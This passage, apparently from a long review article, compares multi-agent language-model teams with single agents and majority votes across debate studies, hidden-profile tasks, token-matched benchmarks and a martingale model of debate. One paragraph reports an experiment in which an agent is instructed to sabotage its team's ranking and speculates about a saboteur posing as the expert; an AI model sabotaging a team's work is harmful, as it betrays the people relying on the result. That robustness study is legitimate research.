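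The 95% interval for the coordination effect runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so debate may have a small advantage that this experiment could not detect. If it does, the content of the messages may not be the reason. In a placebo version, each agent read messages about a different question instead of its peers' answers, and the group still scored 55.0%. Discussion also increased false agreement. The debaters ended up all giving the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

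Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the published tables of nine studies, covering 516 multi-agent configurations, to see whether other researchers' results follow the same pattern. On average, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that sampled repeatedly or worked under a shared limit. In the studies that reported both a single pass and a sampled baseline, teams beat the single pass in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared against the sampled baseline. Only 15 of the 53 leads over the single pass had been clearly larger than chance would explain.

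Under the directional rule, the audit ruled out a gain for 356 configurations and found a gain for 51. The other 109 remained undecided because their baselines had used too few resources.

These figures do not show how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, a single paper supplied 180 of the configurations, and the collection did not come from a systematic search. The teams' deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines but only 1.2 where researchers had matched a resource, and only two studies did so. The one study in Category D favoured teams by 2 points, but it contributed only two comparisons. Under the statistical model, a new study could also modestly favour teams.

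### When the agents hold different evidence

Every agent on MMLU-Pro reads the same question, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran Hidden Profile, a test that divides the evidence among agents. It is adapted from a 1985 experiment by the psychologists Stasser and Titus. Five agents choose among four candidates on ten equally weighted criteria. All five see the same four criteria, which favour the wrong candidate. The other six criteria favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of them. An agent that judges its own evidence correctly will choose wrongly, so voting is unlikely to pick the right candidate and discussion should help.

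| Method, same model, 200 problems | Correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote, one answer from each of the five agents | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote, six answers from each | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Placebo debate | 24.8% | 34,819 |

Debate scored 17 points higher than a vote that used nearly the same amount of compute, but it still did worse than picking a candidate at random, which would be right 25% of the time. The larger vote did worse than the smaller one because extra samples made the vote more likely to choose the agents' shared mistake. A team can therefore beat voting in a fair test and still be useless. When one agent could be given all the evidence, the evaluator should also test a single agent that has it.

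In the logs, the full group of agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6% of the problems. When an agent and its four peers had all named the wrong candidate, the agent abandoned that choice 4% of the time in the real debate, but 63% of the time when it read the placebo messages. The placebo may have scored higher mostly because it led agents to drop the wrong answer, and it also used nearly 50% more tokens.

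The planned analysis found a smaller advantage for debate than the 17-point lead. Debate scored 7.3 points above a curve fitted to votes of up to five answers. A stricter version of the curve reduced that advantage to 3.5 points, with an interval that included zero. The study also used artificial problems and an 8-billion-parameter model, which is far weaker than the leading models of 2026 and may share evidence less reliably.

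### Can messages beat the full context?

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a four-step theoretical argument for expecting a single agent to do at least as well as a multi-agent system.

1. The single agent has the full context *C*, meaning the question and everything else that anyone on the team knows.
2. The messages *M* that the agents exchange derive entirely from *C*, perhaps with some randomness unrelated to the correct answer *Y*.
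3. Processing *C* cannot create new information about *Y*. This is the data-processing inequality, I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*), where I stands for mutual information.
4. So the best possible guess from *C* is at least as accurate as the best possible guess from *M*. Someone with *C* could always write the same messages and then apply the team's own decision rule to them.

For example, a summary of a login function cannot contain more information about the function's flaws than the code does, and it may leave out the line that lets an empty password through.

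The mathematics is sound, but it compares ideal reasoners, which extract everything the context contains. Real models do not, and more computation lets them extract more. A model's own chain of thought also derives entirely from the context, so by the same reasoning it adds no information about the answer, yet thinking for longer often helps. The proof does not involve the number of tokens, although Tran and Kiela use the argument to explain results at a fixed token budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result and notes that it does not imply whether debate or voting will win at equal tokens. In most debates the agents can see the question as well as the messages, so on information alone the inequality gives a tie.

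The argument also assumes, as Tran and Kiela explicitly state, that one agent can hold the full context and use it well. If a model reads a long or noisy context badly, the inequality no longer guarantees that it gets more information from that context than it would from a good set of messages.

### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding the birthplace of a company's founder. They used four models, two question sets and five kinds of team, and limited each team's total thinking tokens to the same cap as the single agent's. In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps, workers solved them in order and a final call combined the results. In the debate team, two agents each answered the question and criticised the other's answer, then a final call chose an answer. The table gives the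 average percentage of correct answers.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

Tran and Kiela set aside the results at 100 tokens, where no system had room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over debate shrank from 3 points at 1,000 tokens to less than 1 point at 10,000.

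Tran and Kiela's main comparison was with the sequential team, but it is debatable whether that counts as a team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies it as one agent thinking in stages, because each step continues the same line of reasoning. If it is excluded, the average difference in Tran and Kiela's results moves from −0.7 points to +0.2, which is a tie.

Systems with the same token cap can also use different numbers of tokens. With a cap of 1,000 tokens on the harder question set, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone wrote roughly 220 to 290 tokens of visible reasoning, while the sequential team wrote roughly 480 to 570. Under the directional rule, the team has no gain in thinking tokens where the single agent used fewer and did as well.

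The same fact weakens the results that favour teams. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro and a cap of 5,000, debate scored 47.0% on this question set and the single agent scored 41.9%. But when Tran and Kiela told the single agent to analyse the question at more length first, it reached 45.5%, so most of debate's lead may have come from getting the model to use its budget.

The two approaches made different mistakes. At the 1,000-token cap, the sequential team running Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 72 questions that the single agent missed, and the single agent solved 124 that the team missed. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes helped it find the right one but sometimes led it away from the question.

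Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the context, using the open model Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Replacing tokens with a mask symbol had a similar effect. Deleting tokens did not give the team a lasting lead, and when they added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. A team can therefore do better with some kinds of damaged context, but this advantage appeared under damage far heavier than most users would encounter.

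### Equal numbers of calls

Question answering may be a poor test of teamwork, since one agent can do all of it. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) instead used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. In the team, a planner set goals, an executor chose each action and a critic stepped in when progress stalled. All three ran on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers used an automated search to improve the prompts, with about the same number of model calls for the team as for a single executor.

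On 134 new tasks, the executor succeeded 65.7% of the time with no added instructions and 75.4% after the search. The team reached 76.9%, two tasks more than the improved executor, and chance could easily explain that difference (*p* = 0.80). On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the team scored 0.185 out of 1 and the single agent 0.245, though chance could explain this difference too.

However, the calls were equal only during the search. On the ALFWorld test, the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent made 18.0. Since the single agent used fewer calls and scored slightly lower, the comparison is undecided under the directional rule. A single agent with 32 calls, perhaps making a second attempt at some tasks, might have outscored the team, but Dylan and colleagues did not test one.

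The equal search budget also left the team with only 64 practice runs, compared with 132 for the single agent, and the search found no useful instructions for the planner or critic. When the researchers equalised the practice runs and let the team make more calls, both systems succeeded 73.9% of the time. So the study is good evidence that these roles added little to this small model. It is weaker evidence about teams whose members run on different or stronger models, where Dylan and colleagues say the result could change.

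When the best of several team designs is chosen by its score on a test, that score overstates how good the design is, just as it does when the best single member is chosen this way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated 20 team designs, none better than the baseline. The winner appeared to have a real advantage 24.6% of the time on the questions used to choose it, compared with 2.0% on fresh questions.

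### When equal tokens are the wrong test

Someone who needs an answer quickly may not care how many tokens it takes. Suppose a program has five separate parts and each takes an agent ten minutes to check. One agent would need 50 minutes, while five agents working at the same time would need ten, plus a few more to combine their findings. Before an urgent release, the team could be the better choice even if it used 20% more tokens and missed a flaw that the single agent would have found.

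Speed is a much stronger argument for dividing work among agents than for having them discuss it. A single model can also generate nine independent answers to one question at the same time, so a vote takes about as long as the slowest answer. In a debate, every agent must finish a round before the next begins. If a developer defends a debate system on speed, the fair baseline is a parallel vote with the same time limit.

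Context limits are another reason to use a team. When the material is too long for one model to read, or to read well, the first step of the data-processing argument fails. The evaluator should then also test the alternative to a team, a single agent that reads the parts in turn and keeps notes.

Separate workspaces may also help when agents have to run tools. Two agents that edit separate copies of a program can run tests at the same time without breaking each other's work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists this among the conditions that might favour a team, but none of the audited comparisons tested it. A fair test would give the baseline the same tools and freedom to reset its workspace. In one audited comparison with unmatched tools, the scores were 96.5% and 57.0%, but the difference may have nothing to do with teamwork.

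## Do teams of language models beat their best member?

Different models make different mistakes, so a team could in principle do better than any member alone. Pappu and colleagues tested this with the four-model teams described earlier, which had no leader or fixed roles and voted after four rounds of discussion.

On most question sets, these teams roughly tied with their best member. They did much worse than that member on tasks where it had information the others lacked. The clearest gain for a team comes from a different study, which tested work that splits into separate parts.

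### Five benchmarks

The teams answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam and MATH-500. Pappu and colleagues deliberately teamed stronger models with weaker ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, GPT-5 scored 29% alone, while its three teammates scored between 12.5% and 15%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

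| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' average | 77.3 | 67.3 | 38.3 | 17.6 | 51.0 |
| Vote without discussion | 83 | 73 | 44 | 14 | 61 |
| Team, expert not named | 86 | 76 | 51 | 28 | 63 |
| Best member over the whole test | 86.5 | 78 | 52 | 29 | 73.5 |
| Team, expert named | 86 | 83 | 60 | 36 | 75 |
| At least one member correct | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79 |

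Pappu and colleagues report relative synergy gaps of 6.3% to 41.1%, all measured against the ceiling in the last row, where a question counts as correct if at least one member answers it correctly. Against the member with the best score on the whole test, the gap is 0.6% to 3.4% on four benchmarks and 14.3% on MATH-500. With only 100 questions, chance could easily explain a difference of one or two points.

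The MATH-500 team was also by far the weakest, with GPT-4o-mini as its best member and GPT-3.5 Turbo as its worst. The other four teams each included at least one strong model from 2025, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, and all four scored within two points of their best member.

The abstract's figure of a loss of up to 41.1% comes from teams that did not know who their expert was, although the abstract gives the impression that they did. For the teams that did know, the gap to the same ceiling ranges from 3.7% on SimpleQA to 24.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. These teams also beat their best fixed member on four of the five benchmarks, but they had help from the answer key. On SimpleQA, the message to the team even stated that the expert's first answer was known to be correct.

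All five teams showed weak synergy, and discussion clearly worked better than a simple vote among the same four models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 28% after discussing its answers, while the vote scored 14%, probably because the three weaker models often outvoted GPT-5. But a developer who already knew that GPT-5 was the strongest could have got 29% from it alone with one model call per question, whereas the team needed at least 24.

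Other ways of running the discussion gave similar results. Pappu and colleagues tried peer debate and a version in which agents could stay silent if they had nothing to add. With no expert named, debate averaged 62.2% over the five benchmarks and the version with silence averaged 62.8%. The standard team averaged 60.8% and the best fixed member 63.8%. Debate beat the best member on GPQA Diamond, 80% to 78%, but a difference that small on 100 questions is weak evidence that debate is better.

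### When one member knows more

On the benchmarks, no member had the right answer every time, but in the survival tasks one member, the expert, was reliably better informed because it had the reasoning behind the official ranking. Teams ranked 15 items for surviving a crash landing on the Moon or a yacht fire at sea. The error is the total number of places by which the items differ from the official ranking. A random ranking would have an error of about 75 on average.

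| Average error (lower is better) | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 |

The teams did much better than chance, but their rankings were about ten places worse than the expert's. Telling the teams which member was the expert made almost no difference, even with an instruction to start from its ranking.

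The transcripts suggest why. In one conversation about the Moon landing, the expert refused to rank a portable heating unit higher because the crew would be on the lit side of the Moon and their spacesuits controlled temperature. A teammate acknowledged these points but still proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 Pro to label such exchanges in 30 conversations per task, and two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with 94% of its labels. On the Moon task, teams fell further behind the expert when their members compromised more (*r* = 0.55) or when the expert gave way (*r* = 0.58), and did better when members deferred more to the expert (*r* = −0.44). The sea task showed the same pattern, but not significantly.

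These correlations are partly built into the task, because the expert had the official reasoning and most changes to its ranking would add errors. The transcripts are good evidence that agents average their views, but they don't show that averaging is generally a mistake. If the named expert had been confident and wrong, averaging would have helped. Pappu and colleagues suspect that agents average because models are trained to be agreeable, but they didn't test models without that training.

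Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight, and found that larger teams fell further behind the expert, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.59 between team size and the shortfall. Every added member was a non-expert. If agents average their rankings, the expert's share of the result falls from a half in a team of two to an eighth in a team of eight. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding uninformed members, and gives little evidence about adding competent ones.

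Averaging may also protect a team from sabotage. In another experiment, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result, and the teams' scores barely fell. They suggest that discussion dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. That is plausible, but each condition had only three runs, and a single saboteur has little power over a final majority vote whatever happens in the discussion. They also didn't test a saboteur who posed as the expert, which would be more dangerous to a team that had learned to defer to experts.

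All the experiments on compromise, team size and sabotage used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024. The results don't show whether current models defer to an expert more readily or are just as inclined to compromise.

### When every member knows something different

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams on Student Body President, a hidden-profile task in which the facts that everyone shares point to the wrong answer. The team ranks four candidates, and each agent has private information about a different one.

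A single agent that received all the information had an average error of 2.6 places. The team's error was 5.0, the same as a random ranking. When the agents learned who had private information about which candidate, the error fell to 3.8, so about half of the shortfall came from not knowing whom to ask. In the survival tasks, by contrast, naming the experts changed little, even when the researchers split the expert information among all four agents.

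The single agent here is a stricter comparison than the team's best member because it had all the facts and no team member did. If privacy rules or separate owners keep the facts apart, no single agent can have them all, and it is fairer to compare discussion with a vote among the partly informed agents. Discussion beat the vote in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, though the team still did worse than chance.

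Frontier models also do poorly on hidden profiles, across many tasks. Pappu and colleagues cite HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks by Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), who found that these models fail to combine scattered information and that their failures resemble human ones.

An agent may have a useful fact but not share it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a game where agents are told to help their teammates and lose nothing by doing so. Among eight models, the more capable ones were not reliably more cooperative, and OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible group result. An explicit protocol roughly doubled the performance of models that failed because they couldn't manage the task. So if a team fails to use information spread among its agents, its developer should probably try explicit rules for sharing it before switching to a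 stronger model.

### Compared with human teams

Pappu and colleagues contrast their results with those of human teams, which they say reliably match their expert's performance once the members know who the expert is. They base this on experiments by Bonner and colleagues (2002) and by Yetton and Bottger in the early 1980s. If the contrast holds, it is important because it would mean that people can make use of a known expert in a way these models can't.

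But Pappu and colleagues didn't run any human teams, so the comparison is between experiments with different participants and procedures. For instance, a team can match its expert more easily when the expert's lead is small. The artificial expert in their study had the reasoning behind the official answer, while the best member of a human group may just be the person who made the best guesses. A convincing test would give people and models the same items, briefing and message about the expert.

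The contrast with human groups also depends on the task. People do badly on hidden profiles too, and psychologists invented these tasks to study that weakness. Human groups also often do worse than their best member when they aren't told who the expert is, as the students did in Meslec and colleagues' plane-crash experiment.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents on tasks that take longer than answering a question and require them to use tools and respond to the results. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five ways of organising the work on six benchmarks. This gave 260 configurations rather than 270 because Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks.

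One of the five arrangements was a single agent. The other four were teams:

- **Independent** agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a **centralised** team, a coordinator divides the task, checks the results and combines them.
- In a **decentralised** team, every agent exchanges messages with every other until they reach a consensus.
- A **hybrid** team has a coordinator and also lets the agents talk to one another.

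In the main experiments, every agent in a team ran on the same model, so the best member was in effect that model working alone. The table shows average success rates in percent. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the relative changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Weakest team reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (analyst work) | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | about 55 (independent) |
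| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | about 21 (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | about 56 (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

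The best team beat the single agent by 81% on financial analysis, and the worst did 70% worse than the single agent on PlanCraft. The average change across all tasks and team types was −0.3%, which is of little use for choosing a system.

The logs show what caused the difference. To judge a merger, one agent can examine news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third the effect on operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and covered each thinly. In PlanCraft, by contrast, one agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

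The independent teams never voted. Their outputs were combined into one answer, mistakes included, so their poor results are not evidence that voting fails.

Kim and colleagues gave the teams and single agents the same reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens per task on average, but the teams used more tokens overall. The centralised team had nearly the same average success rate as the single agent but only about a third as many successes per token, so it must have used roughly three times as many tokens. Where teams lost, this strengthens the evidence against them, because they did worse despite using more tokens. The teams' gain on financial analysis is less certain, because a single agent with three times the tokens would have scored higher than 34.9%, though it would have needed to nearly double its score to match the team.

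Mixing strong and weak models did not change the overall result much. In 13 further tests on BrowseComp-Plus, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the stronger model. In one exception, a weak Anthropic model coordinating strong ones reached 42%, compared with 32% when all the models were strong.

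### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule to predict when a team will help. They concluded that adding agents tends not to be worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They reason that a strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

The number comes from a regression, a statistical model that relates success to features of the task and the team. In that model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

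0.040 − 0.236 × *b*

where *b* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at *b* = 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold is imprecise. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were known exactly, the interval for the threshold would run from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

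Kim and colleagues' 260 configurations also provide much less independent evidence for the rule than their number suggests, because they come from six benchmarks and results from the same benchmark tend to resemble one another. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term that expresses the threshold, where a high single-agent score reduces the benefit of more agents, was no longer a confirmed effect. The single agent's score remained a significant predictor of success, but its coefficient is positive, which only means that teams do well on the tasks where one agent does well.

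Kim and colleagues have better evidence from a separate check, in which the threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). The check used SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, with only 20 tasks per configuration, so results were typically uncertain by 20 points either way. The averages also include exceptions. Single agents scored well above the threshold on WorkBench, but the decentralised team still did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench, single agents scored well below the threshold, but the centralised team did much worse.

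The claims became more modest as the study grew. In January 2026, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) presented results from 180 configurations as the first quantitative scaling principles for agent systems. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Its model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but those came from benchmarks also used to fit it. The model predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark left out entirely.

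The 45% threshold still makes sense as a rule of thumb. A developer can measure a single agent first and build a team only if that agent often fails and the task divides naturally. Models have improved since this study, so single agents probably now score above 45% on more of these tasks, which would leave fewer worth giving to a team.

### How far do errors spread?

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents failed 17 times as many tasks, because single agents failed about 53% of the time and even a team that failed every task would have less than double that rate.

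The figure is a "trace-level" estimate, based on the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues also define a simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which puts amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams succeed 37.0% of the time on average, against 46.6% for single agents, so their failure rates are 63.0% and 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2.

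Teams in which an agent checks the work do better on both measures. Judging from the logs, a coordinator seems particularly good at catching omissions. Agents left out a relevant fact in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently and in 8.3% when a coordinator combined their work. But more structure was not always better. Misunderstandings and conflicts over who should do what affected 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams and only 1.8% in centralised ones.

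Coordination also takes more turns as teams grow. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a hybrid team took 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages that predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. When they varied the number of agents from one to nine, teams running the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

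### Research, long documents and stories

Research suits teams because several agents can follow different leads at once. In 2025 Anthropic described its own multi-agent research system, which Kim and colleagues cite as using about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic was evaluating its own system, and a comparison with chat doesn't show what a single agent could have found with the same number of tokens. On Kim and colleagues' web research benchmark, the best team scored only 2.9 points higher than a single agent. Anthropic's enthusiasm may still be justified for questions much broader than those in the benchmark, where a single agent would run out of time or room in its context.

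There is less evidence that teams help with long material. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which several agents split a context too long for one, but their own experiments measured speed, and Kim and colleagues didn't vary the length of the material. It is therefore still unclear how much accuracy a team gains over one agent that reads in stages.

In creative work, a team doesn't have to agree on one correct answer, so different views may be more useful. *CURIOUSTOGETHER* (Borah, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of small open models on eight tasks, including writing stories and proposing scientific hypotheses. Groups whose agents were told to ask one another questions, such as what twist might surprise the reader, did better on seven of the tasks than groups without the questions. The variety of ideas in their stories also rose by up to 20.6%.

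That result compares one kind of team with another, but Borah and colleagues also tested a single agent that criticised and revised its own work using about the same number of tokens. They report that the questioning teams gave better quality for the tokens they used. However, they measured variety by how much the sentences of a story differ in meaning, and they built each team's story by joining the agents' contributions end to end. A story by several authors will tend to score well on this measure even if it doesn't hold together, so readers would have to judge whether the team wrote a better story.

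## Does discussion among models produce better answers than a vote?

Researchers usually trace peer debate to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which Du, Li and colleagues published in 2023. The idea is that a model may detect its own mistake when given another model's reasoning. A vote on the agents' first answers takes less compute than the full debate, so the discussion is worthwhile only if it makes the final vote more accurate.

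### How a peer debate works

1. Several agents, often copies of one model, answer the question separately and explain their reasoning. Copies give different answers because a model picks its words partly at random.
2. Each agent receives the question again, along with its own answer and the other agents' answers, and writes a new answer.
3. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds. They all write at the same time, so each one reads only what the others wrote in the round before.
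4. The most frequent answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

In sparse debates, each agent reads only some of the other agents' answers. In centralised debates, one agent reads all the answers and writes the next one for the group.

The prompt's wording in step 2 may affect the result. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) follows Du and colleagues in telling each agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give "an updated answer". A model could easily treat this as a hint that its first answer was wrong, even when it was right.

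### What a vote gains on its own

The earlier figure of 68% for a vote of five independent agents, each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, is the chance that three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

A vote among 25 agents would be right about 85% of the time, and a vote among 101 agents about 98%, even though no agent has learned anything from another.

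When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one may win without a majority because the wrong answers split the remaining votes. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove that a large enough vote will almost certainly find the right answer if agents are more likely to give it than any other single answer. Their guarantee is weak for small groups, though. For five agents that are each right 60% of the time, their formula gives a minimum accuracy of only 9.5% for the vote.

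The figure of 68.3% also depends on the agents making their mistakes independently, and copies of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose that each agent is right 90% of the time on half the questions but only 30% of the time on the other half, where most copies give the same wrong answer. Each agent is still right 60% of the time overall. A vote of five gets 99% of the easy half right but only 16% of the hard half, which averages to 57.7%, lower than a single agent's 60%. Adding more voters would push the vote's accuracy down towards 50%.

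Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, describe the loss as a smaller effective number of agents:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the actual number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between their answers, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only two. Discussion tends to raise the correlation because the agents read much the same messages. A debate therefore has to improve the individual answers enough to make up for the lost independence.

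### Debate against the debaters' own first vote

Choi and colleagues tested this with groups of five copies of a small open model, either Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The seven question sets covered arithmetic, school maths problems (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic, common sense, choosing the most likely continuation of a text, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two replies. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers when every agent reads all the other agents' responses.

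| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Five agents, two rounds of discussion | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five agents, three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Five agents, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote on five answers, no discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averages these results over both models and gets 0.670 for one agent, 0.747 for the vote and 0.715 for two rounds of debate. Voting alone adds 7.6 points and debate adds 4.5, so the discussion lost about 3 of the points gained by voting. Someone who compared debate only with a single agent would miss this loss and probably credit the discussion with the 4.5-point gain.

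Almost all of that loss comes from the two maths sets, where the vote leads by an average of 10.8 points. On the other five sets, the vote scores 67.6% and debate 67.5%. These results are good evidence that discussion did not help these models in general, but they show clear harm only in maths.

The researchers also found a reason why earlier studies may have favoured debate. A program has to find the final answer in each agent's text, and if it fails, a correct answer counts as wrong. With the method that Du and colleagues used, Qwen scored 75.3% on GSM8K after debating and 67.0% with a vote. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put their final answers in a standard format, Qwen scored 88.7% after debating and 94.0% with a vote. Revising their answers during debate may simply have given the agents another chance to write them in a form the program could read.

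The results were similar with stronger models. For three GPT-4 agents, one round of discussion changed the score by at most one point on each of four sets. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on the medical questions and the vote scored 82.4%, a difference of about five questions out of 272. On GSM8K, a group with mixed roles scored far lower with debate (80.3%) than with a vote (93.7%).

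A vote also works only when agents can give the same answer. No two summaries of a news article are the same, so Choi and colleagues instead tracked the best agent's score across rounds of discussion, and it hardly changed. This is weak evidence about writing because the test used 30 articles and scored the summaries by word overlap.

### Why discussion might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer, and the agent's probability of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total count. An agent with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one is therefore right 60% of the time. In each round of discussion, the agent adds one to an answer's count each time it reads that answer.

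Suppose five agents all start with counts of 3 to 2 and each reads all five answers, including its own. The number of right answers among the five varies by chance.

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3/10 = 30% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 4/10 = 40% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 5/10 = 50% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 6/10 = 60% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 7/10 = 70% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 8/10 = 80% |

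The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%. Chance can make the agent more or less confident in the truth in any one round, but its expected belief stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a **martingale**. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

The theorem applies to one agent's belief, and the group's vote can get worse even while that belief holds steady. In the example, all five agents read the same answers, so their beliefs rise or fall together. After one round of discussion, their vote is right 66.7% of the time, down from 68.3% before it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves more generally that when agents imitate their peers, the vote's accuracy falls towards that of a single answer.

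The result rests on several assumptions:

- Agents answer at random in proportion to their counts, and all revise at the same time.
- Every answer adds exactly one count, whether the agent that gave it has a proof or a guess.
- The agents that an agent reads have the same average belief in the right answer as it does. This holds if all the agents start with the same belief and everyone reads everyone, but it can fail if they form a line or a ring and read only their neighbours.

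The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that every answer counts the same. That assumption rules out what supporters of debate hope for, which is that one agent will persuade the others with a better argument. The theorem shows what happens when agents only count answers, so it can't establish whether real models also respond to the quality of an argument.

To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the five agents over five rounds. On most sets it stayed nearly flat, as predicted. Qwen's accuracy on medical questions, for instance, was 80.2% in both the first and last rounds. On formal logic, however, it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

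On arithmetic, Qwen's agents averaged 54.0% in round 1, while single agents in separate runs averaged 81.4%. The paper's numbering suggests that round 1 is the first round after the agents read one another's answers. If so, most of the drop in accuracy happened before accuracy leveled off, and the theorem would not explain that drop.

### When discussion corrects more than it misleads

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simpler model that allows accuracy to rise or fall. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with some fixed probability and a right agent becomes wrong with another. If *p* is the agents' average accuracy, then

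change in one round = (1 − *p*) × chance of correction − *p* × chance of being misled

Setting the change to zero gives the **conformity threshold**:

threshold = chance of correction / (chance of correction + chance of being misled)

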